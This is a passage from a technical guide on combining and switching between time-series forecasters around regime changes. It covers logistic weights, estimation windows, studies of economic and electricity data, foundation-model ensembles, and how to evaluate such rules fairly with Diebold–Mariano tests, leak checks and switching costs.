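With σ = 1, the best window in the example is five or six steps, which gives 0.29 per step, or 5.8 over the whole shift. This is only slightly better than equal weights, even though the window suits the speed of the shift.

*ECHO* (2026) uses weights of this type to combine two corrections to a model's forecast, one based on historical analogues and the other on recent errors. It also computes exponential weights from a longer and a shorter record of past losses. Both records include only forecasts issued at least one forecast horizon apart, so the periods they cover do not overlap.

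### Smooth-transition weights

A practitioner who expects a gradual shift can also fix the shape of the change in the weights in advance. A smooth-transition model usually gives the new forecaster the logistic weight

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−γ(*s* − *c*))),

where *s* is time or an observed quantity that signals the regime, *c* is the value of *s* at which the weight reaches one half, and γ sets the speed. The weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent while *s* increases by 4.4/γ. A very large γ amounts to switching by date, and a γ close to zero leaves the weights nearly equal throughout.

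In the 20-step example, with *s* as time and *c* at the midpoint, γ = 0.25 keeps the logistic weight within 0.08 of the ideal weight, with no lag and a total squared error of about 0.16. Centering the curve five steps too early or too late raises that error to about 4.3. The speed γ is also hard to estimate after an abrupt shift, because all large values give almost the same weights.

The two examples in *The combination of forecasts using changing weights* compared weights that follow a logistic curve only with a fixed linear combination, so they do not show whether those weights do better than weights based on recent errors.

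### Data from before the break

The new forecaster is often the old model retrained on recent data, so the practitioner has to decide how much data from before the break to keep. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that using only the data since the break often does not minimize the squared forecast error, because older data add bias but reduce variance. For linear regressions whose inputs are independent of the noise, they prove that the best share of older data is larger when the break is small, when few steps have passed since it, and when the noise increased at the break.

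When a forecaster predicts the average of its training data, a change in noise can determine whether including observations from before a level shift reduces its error. Suppose the level shifted by 1 five steps ago. If the noise variance rose from 1 to 4 at the same time, averaging only the five new observations gives an expected squared estimation error of 4/5 = 0.8. Adding five older observations lowers the error to 0.5, the sum of a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of (5 × 4 + 5 × 1)/100 = 0.25. If the variance instead fell from 4 to 1, adding the older observations raises the error from 0.2 to 0.5.

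In practice, the date of the break is uncertain too. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated several types of break 5,000 times each, in series of 100 to 200 observations. When an input's coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5, the best methods averaged forecasts from many training windows without trying to date the break. When it rose from 1 to 2, estimating the date first worked better. This is because small breaks are hard to date. When the smaller break occurred at step 25 of 100, the average estimated date was step 16.

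A formula that balanced bias against variance did slightly worse overall than training only on the data after the estimated break, because it also needs an estimate of the break's size. When only the noise variance changed, training on the full record was generally best.

### Repeated breaks and economic series

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared ways of forecasting soon after a break. Three of them give more weight to recent data without looking for breaks:

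- A rolling window trains on only the last 20 or 60 observations.
- Averaging over windows trains the model on every window that ends at the latest observation, then averages the forecasts equally.
- Exponential discounting works as described earlier, but on the model's training data instead of the forecasters' losses. The slow version reduces the weight by 5 per cent per step, and the fast version averages forecasts from discounts of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

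The fourth method, monitoring, tests for a break at every step by checking whether the sum of the model's one-step errors has crossed a boundary. Five steps after a detection, it starts gradually moving weight from the model trained on the full record to one trained only on data since the detection.

The methods differ in how quickly they respond to a shift. When the forecast is an average of 100 past observations, averaging over windows puts 52 per cent of the weight on the latest 20, slow discounting puts 64 per cent and fast discounting puts 96 per cent.

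#### Single breaks

The first simulations had a single break at step 110, and the researchers scored the forecasts from step 100 to step 150. The table shows results for a model that predicts each value from the previous one, when its intercept shifts from 0. Each number is the root mean squared error divided by that of the same model trained on the full record, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

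| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.2 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-step blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window, 20 steps | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window, 60 steps | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Averaging over windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Slow discounting | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
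| Fast discounting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

No method is best in every column. The short rolling window gains most from a large shift and loses 9 per cent when there is none. Monitoring never does harm here, but gains little even from the largest shift. This is partly due to the design, because the test takes time to detect the break and the blend then takes up much of the remaining period. With a 60-step blend, the new model could not have reached full weight before scoring ended.

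#### Recurring breaks

The next simulations had breaks at random times. In the simplest, the series was a level plus noise, and each break added a random jump to the level. When a break came every ten steps on average and the jumps were between −1 and 1, the relative error was 0.38 for fast discounting, 0.41 for the short rolling window and 0.60 for averaging over windows. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010), an earlier version of the study, proves the same general ranking for this type of series, with discounting first, then rolling windows, then averaging over windows. It finds no clear ranking for breaks at fixed dates.

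The ranking changed when the model also used the previous value and each break drew a new intercept or coefficient from a fixed range. Fast discounting then often did worse than using the full record. Slow discounting was best for large breaks, and averaging over windows was best for small ones. One likely reason is that random jumps in a level accumulate, so old data become steadily less useful, whereas a parameter redrawn from a fixed range can return close to an earlier value.

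#### UK and US data

Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 quarterly UK series and 97 US series. The table shows the average relative error, where a value below 1 again means an improvement on using the full record.

| Test period | Monitoring, 40 quarters | Rolling window, 40 quarters | Averaging over windows | Slow discounting | Fast discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
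| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.31 |

A break test on the whole record found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones, which fits the larger gains in the UK. Averaging over windows was best or tied for best in four of the five periods. But in the earliest US period, no method beat the full record on average, and averaging over windows was significantly worse on 12 series and significantly better on none.

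Fast discounting did so badly because it leaves little data for estimating the model's two coefficients. A 20 per cent discount makes the estimates about as noisy as those from nine observations.

### The 2020 lockdown in France

The COVID-19 lockdown caused an abrupt shift in French electricity demand, followed by a slower recovery. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, combined 12 forecasters, starting from a standard model trained on half-hourly data from 2012 to August 2019. The standard model predicts demand from the temperature, the calendar and past demand. The other forecasters included:

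- an adaptive model, which rescales the standard model's effects after every outcome and allows for a sudden change at the lockdown date
- an Italian-adjusted model, which applies the changes seen in Italy, where lockdown began a week earlier
- a Saturday model, which treats every day as a Saturday, because weekday demand during lockdown resembled Saturday demand

An averaging algorithm updated the weights using past performance. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error of these four forecasters and of the average with and without the Saturday model.

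| Forecaster | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Adaptive model with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Italian-adjusted model | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Saturday model | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Average without the Saturday model | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Average with the Saturday model | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

In the first month, the Saturday model was the worst of these four forecasters, but adding it made the average better than any single one. The other forecasters tended to predict too much demand, and an average with positive weights can't fall below its lowest member. The Saturday model predicted too little, so including it could bring the average closer to actual demand. Error-based switching would rarely have selected such a forecaster, because it rarely has the smallest recent error.

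The best forecaster also changed within the lockdown. On the first two days, the Italian-adjusted model's root mean squared error was 1,984 megawatts, against 2,674 for the adaptive model and 3,005 for the standard one. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the Italian-adjusted model did worse than the standard one.

Six of the 12 forecasters joined on the lockdown date with one-twelfth of the weight each, so half the total weight moved at once and the averaging algorithm did not have to detect the shift by itself. This combines switching by date with averaging on recent errors, which was possible because the date was known. The researchers also used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, which made every error smaller than it would have been in real use.

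### Combining recent and long-run weights

*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same slow recovery of exponential weights in an example where the better of two forecasters changes halfway through 100 steps. Even with a learning rate of 1, the weight on the forecaster that is now better catches up only at the end.

*OneNet* combines two neural forecasters, one that treats each series separately and one that also uses the relations between series. It adds a second set of weights, which respond to the latest step, to the exponential weights and rescales the sums. A small neural network sets these extra weights from the two forecasts and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues tested OneNet on two electricity-transformer datasets, a weather dataset and a dataset of electricity use by 321 customers. The table shows the average mean squared error over forecasts 1, 24 and 48 steps ahead.

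| Method | All four datasets | Without the 321-customer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Second forecaster alone | 1.594 | 0.322 |
| Equal weights | 0.918 | 0.268 |
| Exponential weights | 0.797 | 0.282 |
| *OneNet* | 0.747 | 0.260 |

Most of the improvement over the single forecaster came from averaging, rather than from the choice of weights. *OneNet* beat exponential weights by 6 per cent overall, but the 321-customer dataset dominates that figure because its errors are many times larger than the other datasets'. Without it, equal weights beat exponential weights, and *OneNet* beat equal weights by only 3 per cent.

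The longer-horizon results may also overstate accuracy. The full outcome of a 48-step forecast takes 48 steps to arrive, but Zhang and colleagues describe the true values as revealed before the next round. *Training on the Future* (2026) calls such updates leaky because they use outcomes not yet observed, and it sets the minimum delay equal to the forecast horizon. *Act Now* (2024) reports that many online forecasting methods stop working properly without this leakage. One-step forecasts can't have this problem. On those, *OneNet*'s average error was about 4 per cent below that of equal weights, while exponential weights did slightly worse than equal weights.

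Some newer methods try to adapt before forecast errors are known. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes one called PROCEED, which compares the current inputs with those of the latest forecast whose outcome is fully known, then adjusts the model's parameters according to the difference. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs look the same, PROCEED can't detect the shift until the forecast errors are known.

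### Combinations with foundation models

Since 2025, much of the work on combining forecasters has involved foundation models, which learn from many time series and can forecast a new one without further training. Their parameters usually stay fixed in use, so they can't learn a new regime from their errors.

*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdapTS, which pairs a fixed foundation model with a simple linear forecaster that learns from the series as it arrives. Like *OneNet*, AdapTS combines long-run and recent evidence. It computes slow exponential weights from all past losses and fast ones from only the latest losses, then uses a third exponential weighting to set how much each counts.

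AdapTS reduced the error in every test of five foundation models on nine datasets at horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps. The reductions ranged from about 0.1 per cent to over half. The tests left out two datasets that one of the models had trained on. Using both sets of weights did better than using either alone, and equal weights did poorly.

But the tests mainly compare AdapTS with the foundation model alone, so the gain includes the benefit of adding a forecaster trained on the series itself. On one dataset, the foundation model's weight tended to fall over time as the linear forecaster learned. The ranking of two forecasters can therefore shift gradually even when the series has not changed regime. AdapTS also updates its weights only once every 200 steps in these tests, or about eight days of hourly data, which is slow for an abrupt shift.

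#### Combining several foundation models

Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Synapse*, combine six foundation models, weighting each in inverse proportion to its recent errors. They first found that the best model, chosen with hindsight, changed on about half the steps for transport and web data, but on only 14 per cent for economic and financial data. If the best model were drawn at random from the six at each step, it would change on 83 per cent of steps, so the leads last longer than they would by chance. However, as with the household electricity data, frequent changes of leader do not show that a real-time rule could follow them.

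*Synapse* also updates its weights within the forecast horizon, before any outcomes arrive. At each future step, it treats the median of its own combined forecast as the outcome, scores every model against it and adjusts the weights for the next step. The table shows the results on 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets. The first score evaluates the whole forecast distribution, and the second measures the error of a single-number forecast. Lower is better for both.

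| Method | Distribution score | Single-number score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| Median of the six models | 0.517 | 0.762 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 0.507 | 0.738 |
| *Synapse* | 0.496 | 0.719 |

*Synapse* beat the best single model by about 4 per cent on the distribution score. Roughly half of its gain over the median came from mixing the models' distributions, and the other half from changing the weights. Changing the weights helped most on web and cloud-computing data, made almost no difference on sales data, and made the scores slightly worse on nature data. *Synapse* ranked the model that turned out best first on 24 per cent of steps, compared with 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

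*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that changing weights can become unstable when the signal used to set them is noisy or has itself shifted, and that running every model takes more computation than running one. It leaves open whether averaging models consistently beats selecting one.

An abrupt shift is a particular risk for *Synapse*. Das and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the models against the combined forecast can favor those that agree with the consensus over an outlier that is right. If only one of the six models has picked up the new regime, the method will keep reducing that model's weight over the horizon until real outcomes arrive.

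## Judge the rule on data it has not seen

By this stage the practitioner has a rule with an error window, a sharing rate or a boundary width. If past errors shaped those settings, the rule will look better on the same errors than it will in use. A fair trial goes as follows:

1. Set aside a scoring period, and choose the loss before running anything.
2. Use only earlier data to choose the forecasters, the change points and the rule's settings.
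3. Run the rule and its benchmarks through the scoring period in time order, adding the cost of every change of forecaster.
4. Compare the losses inside and outside the boundary separately.
5. Check whether the difference could be luck, counting regime changes rather than days.

### Benchmarks

The rule has to beat an equal-weight average, switching by date, and the single forecaster with the lowest loss before the scoring period began.

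The 1953 airline record shows why one benchmark is not enough. Suppose a practitioner chooses a forecaster by its errors from January to June, then scores every method on July to December.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, July–December |
|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, the better forecaster up to June | 228 |
| Error-based switching, one-month window | 166 |
| Equal weights | 94 |
| Error-weighted averaging, one-month window | 92 |
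| Box–Jenkins, the better forecaster in hindsight | 86 |

Switching cuts the error of the forecaster chosen in advance by 27 per cent, but equal weights do better, at 94.

In Prague, with four change points, the averaging rule's gas forecast error was 5.0 per cent lower than the single collection's but only 0.2 per cent lower than with switching by date. Only the second figure measures the benefit of using recent errors.

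No switching rule can have a lower loss than the best sequence in hindsight with the same cap on switches. In the earlier eight-step example, the best single forecaster has a total loss of 19, and the best sequence with up to two switches has 13. A switching rule with a one-step window that starts on A has 17, so it captured a third of the possible gain. Averaging the forecasters can give a lower loss than the best sequence.

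Benchmarks should also be tuned as carefully as the rule. Chen and colleagues tuned their univariate and macroeconomic models in real time, as they did their microdata model, so that extra tuning could not explain the microdata model's lead.

The rule may fail because of a bug in the code. Balsubramani checked for this by running the same program on the artificial stream with planted changes. On the real streams, the best of the paper's own schedules finished 1.41 units of loss behind the best single forecaster. On a longer, 6,380-step version of the artificial stream, the program finished 323.8 units ahead, so it could find a gain when there was one.

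### Losses inside and outside the boundary

With four change points, the Prague boundaries cover 56 days a year, or 15 per cent of all days. Suppose the average daily loss is 100 both inside and outside the boundaries, and a rule cuts it by 10 per cent inside them. Over 100 days, the loss inside falls from 1,500 to 1,350 and the loss outside stays at 8,500. The total falls from 10,000 to 9,850, or 1.5 per cent.

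The overall gain is the gain on boundary days multiplied by their share of the total loss. If boundary days are twice as hard to forecast, that share is 26 per cent, so a 10 per cent gain on those days is a 2.6 per cent gain overall.

A single total can also hide where a rule gains and where it loses. A rule that runs all year, such as fixed share, might gain 10 per cent inside the boundaries but lose 2 per cent outside them, because it always keeps some weight on the worse forecaster. Its total would be 10,020, slightly worse than the benchmark. The separate scores show that the rule is worth using only near the change points.

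If the rule and the benchmark use the same forecaster outside the boundary, their losses there should be identical. A difference means something else changed. In the Prague system, the losses probably differed because the boundary rules trained each collection on days from the neighbouring segment.

Scoring boundary days separately also makes a real gain easier to detect. Suppose the loss differences are equally noisy on all days, but the gain occurs only on boundary days, which make up 15 per cent of the sample. The test statistic for all days is then only √0.15 times, or 39 per cent of, the statistic for boundary days alone, so a convincing 3.0 falls to 1.2.

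*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) recommends local measures of performance over averages for this kind of series. *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2023) makes the comparison depend on an economic variable and estimates the threshold at which the forecasters' relative performance changes. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) compares many methods at once within a given economic state, such as a period of financial stress. With any of these approaches, the practitioner has to fix the dates that count as "inside" before scoring, or the choice of dates will shift to favor the days on which the rule did well.

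### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed their test in 1995. Subtract the benchmark's loss from the rule's loss at each step, and call the average of these *n* differences *d̄*. The statistic is

*d̄* / √(*V*/*n*), with *V* = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + … + γ_(*h*−1)),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γ_*k* is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart, and *h* is the forecast horizon. A negative value favors the rule, and a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level.

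The covariances are there because neighbouring losses overlap. Forecasts made 24 steps ahead on consecutive days share 23 days of surprises, so 24 bad days in a row may be one piece of bad luck. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses this formula with a small-sample correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies the statistic by

√((*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*)

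and compares it with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 200 forecasts made 24 steps ahead, the factor is 0.88, so a statistic of 2.1 shrinks to 1.85 and is no longer significant.

*Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that, for forecasts several steps ahead, the plain sum of covariances can make *V* negative in small samples. The Newey–West estimator avoids this by giving more distant covariances smaller weights. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses an estimator of this kind on samples of just over 200 forecasts. A system that issues 24 hourly forecasts at midnight can avoid much of the overlap by averaging their losses into one per day.

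#### Correlation beyond the horizon

Stopping at *h* − 1 covariances assumes that both forecasters are close to optimal, since an optimal forecaster's errors are uncorrelated beyond *h* − 1 lags. This assumption fails around a regime change, because an old forecaster that is now biased stays biased for weeks, and the loss difference stays on one side of zero.

Suppose 2,555 daily loss differences, covering seven years, have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the days are independent, the statistic is 5.1. If the correlation between differences is 0.9 at a lag of one day and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further day, the true *V* is 19 times as large and the statistic is 1.2. The record is then as informative as 134 independent days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes an alternative that includes covariances up to lag *n*^(1/4), which is 7 here. It gives a statistic of 1.6,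 which is still too high.

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated two equally accurate forecasters to see how often a test would wrongly find a difference between them. One forecaster followed a predictor but had a constant bias, and the other ignored the predictor. With 50 forecasts and a short range of covariances, a test at the 5 per cent level rejected equal accuracy 5.5 per cent of the time when the predictor had no memory, and 35 per cent of the time when its correlation from one step to the next was 0.9. Using the longest possible range of covariances, with critical values to match, reduced the 35 per cent to 18 per cent.

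Real differences in accuracy also became harder to detect. With the short range, the test detected a fixed gap in accuracy 89 per cent of the time when the predictor had no memory, and 24 per cent of the time when its correlation was 0.75. It can therefore be harder to show that a forecast beats a bad benchmark than a good one, because the bad benchmark's errors are so persistent. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 per cent over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, the constant's mean squared error was 1.42 and the model's was 0.14, yet they report that the test did not reject equal accuracy even at short horizons.

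#### Few changes mean little evidence

A rule for handling regime changes can be tested only when a regime changes, so seven years of data with one change each provide seven trials, whether the data are daily or hourly.

A simple remedy is to total the loss the rule saved around each change and treat each total as one observation. Suppose the savings in seven springs were 6, 2, −1, 5, 0, 3 and −1. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 2.83, and the t-statistic is 2/(2.83/√7) = 1.87. With six degrees of freedom, it would need to exceed 2.45 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. If the period around each change lasts 14 days and the daily savings have a standard deviation of 0.5, treating the 98 days as independent gives a t-statistic of 2.83, which looks highly significant. The seven totals also show that the rule saved nothing or did harm in three springs, which the mean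 alone would not show.

A test that counts wins and losses cannot reach significance at the 5% level with five or fewer regime changes. If a rule is no better than its benchmark, it has a 1/32 chance of winning at all five changes and the same chance of losing at all five, so even a perfect record has a two-sided p-value of 0.06. It takes six wins out of six to get below 0.05. Testing the rule on other series adds changes, provided that their regimes don't all change together, but moving from daily to hourly data does not.

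Svoboda and colleagues ran the Diebold–Mariano test on the Prague forecasts and report p-values below 0.05 for most systems that use change points, compared with the quarterly collections and the neural networks. These results support dividing the year at change points, but they don't show whether either boundary rule beats switching by date, which is the comparison that matters here.

### Leaks from the scored years

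A leak is any information from the scoring period that reaches the rule before it should. The common ones are:

- **Settings.** The practitioner tries several window lengths, sharing rates or boundary widths and reports the one with the lowest loss on the scored years.
- **Change points.** The dates come from an algorithm that has seen the years being scored. Leaving those years out of the scoring, as Svoboda and colleagues did with 2013, avoids this.
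- **Scales.** The largest error in the whole record sets the scale of the losses, and so the learning rate. Balsubramani fixed the scale on an early stretch and excluded that stretch from scoring.
- **The list of series.** For a test on shares from 2020 to 2026, Liu and Hsieh removed every company that joined or left the S&P 500 index in that time, which nobody could have done in 2020.
- **Outcomes.** The rule learns from revised figures, or from outcomes that had not yet arrived when it made the forecast.

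The first leak is the easiest to miss. Suppose ten window lengths are equally good, but their measured losses have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The one with the lowest measured loss will look about 1.5 per cent better than it is, which is as large as the whole overall gain in the boundary example. Neighbouring window lengths give similar forecasts, so the real bias is smaller, but it never makes the benchmark look better.

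This leak could affect one part of the Prague experiment, the comparison of 4, 7 and 13 change points, which uses the errors from 2014 to 2020. Anyone who chooses four change points because they did best in that comparison needs later data to measure how well they work.

Holding back a long final period leaves fewer regime changes for choosing the settings, and these changes are already scarce. With a short record, it is better to choose the settings again each year from all earlier years and score only the year that follows. In an eight-year record with four changes a year, the first year could supply the dates and the second the initial settings. That leaves six years to score, containing 24 changes, each scored with settings chosen without that year's data.

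### The cost of changing forecasters

Switching forecasters can itself cause a loss, as when a planner has to redo a schedule. The rule's total loss should include this before the rule is compared with equal weights, which never change.

Noise alone can make a rule switch often. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their loss differences are independent and normal, a switching rule with a seven-step window changes forecaster on arccos(6/7)/π, or 17 per cent, of steps. In a year of daily forecasts, that is 63 changes, compared with 44 for a 14-step window. A rule that saves 0.03 units a day saves 11 in a year, which is less than the 12.6 units that 63 changes would lose at 0.2 units each.

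Averaging also incurs trading costs. In the September 2026 study by Liu and Hsieh, which takes a weighted average of share portfolios built from different windows, every trade costs 0.1 per cent of the amount traded. Suppose one portfolio holds only share X, another holds only share Y, and neither trades. Moving all the weight from one to the other still means selling X and buying Y, which costs 0.2 per cent of the account. Fixed share makes small trades of this kind all the time, because losses make the weights less equal and sharing makes them more equal again. With trading costs, the sharing rate that gives the best regret bound is therefore lower than the usual one.

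In their tests on real shares, exponential weights earned 21 per cent after costs and fixed share 18 per cent on 30 large US companies from 2021 to 2024, but six of the eight single windows earned more than either. On the S&P 500 shares, three of the eight windows earned more than either. The averages had smaller worst falls than any single window in both tests, so they reduced risk. But the weights stayed close to equal throughout, and the published tables don't include an equal-weight average of the eight windows, so we can't tell whether the weighting rule contributed anything.

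#### A minimum margin

The rule can keep its current forecaster until another one's error is smaller by a set amount. In the airline record, the one-month switching rule switches three times, in August, November and December. With a required margin of at least 2, it switches only in August. Its mean squared error for July to December stays at 166, because the two versions use different forecasters only in November, when both forecasters missed by 12.

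The margin should be large enough to make up for the loss from switching. If a switch adds 5 units of loss and a lead usually lasts 50 days, the new forecaster has to reduce the loss by at least 0.1 units a day. A recent lead tends to overstate the true one because it is partly due to luck, so it is reasonable to require a larger margin.

#### A holding period

Alternatively, the rule can keep each forecaster for a minimum number of steps. A 14-day holding period allows at most 26 changes a year. But a mistaken switch, or a real regime change just after a switch, leaves the rule with the wrong forecaster for up to two weeks.

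*Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) analyses a related trade-off for an algorithm that restarts every *k* steps and incurs a fixed penalty each time it changes its decision. If the best decision changes τ times in *T* steps, one part of the algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to *k*τ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, because longer periods between restarts delay its response. Another part grows at least in proportion to *T*/√*k* because each restart adds regret. The two parts balance when *k* is proportional to (*T*/τ)^(2/3). If holding periods follow the same pattern, regimes that last eight times as long justify a holding period four times as long.

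### Symptoms and remedies

When a rule loses to its benchmarks, a plot of its weights or choices over time often shows why.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent reversals between forecasters | The forecasters are about equally good, or the error window is too short | Lengthen the window, add a margin or holding period, or use equal weights |
| Slow recovery after a regime change | Exponential weights without sharing, a long window, or losses that arrive late | Add a sharing step, shorten the window, or switch by date if the date is predictable |
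| Weights stuck near one half | Noise common to both forecasters dominates their errors, the learning rate is too low, or the sharing rate is too high | Subtract an estimate of the noise variance, raise the learning rate, or share less; if the forecasters really are similar, keep equal weights |
| Gains in one regime only | One forecaster is better only in that regime, or a single unusual change produced the whole gain | Score each regime and each change separately, use the rule only where it helps, and wait for more changes before relying on it |
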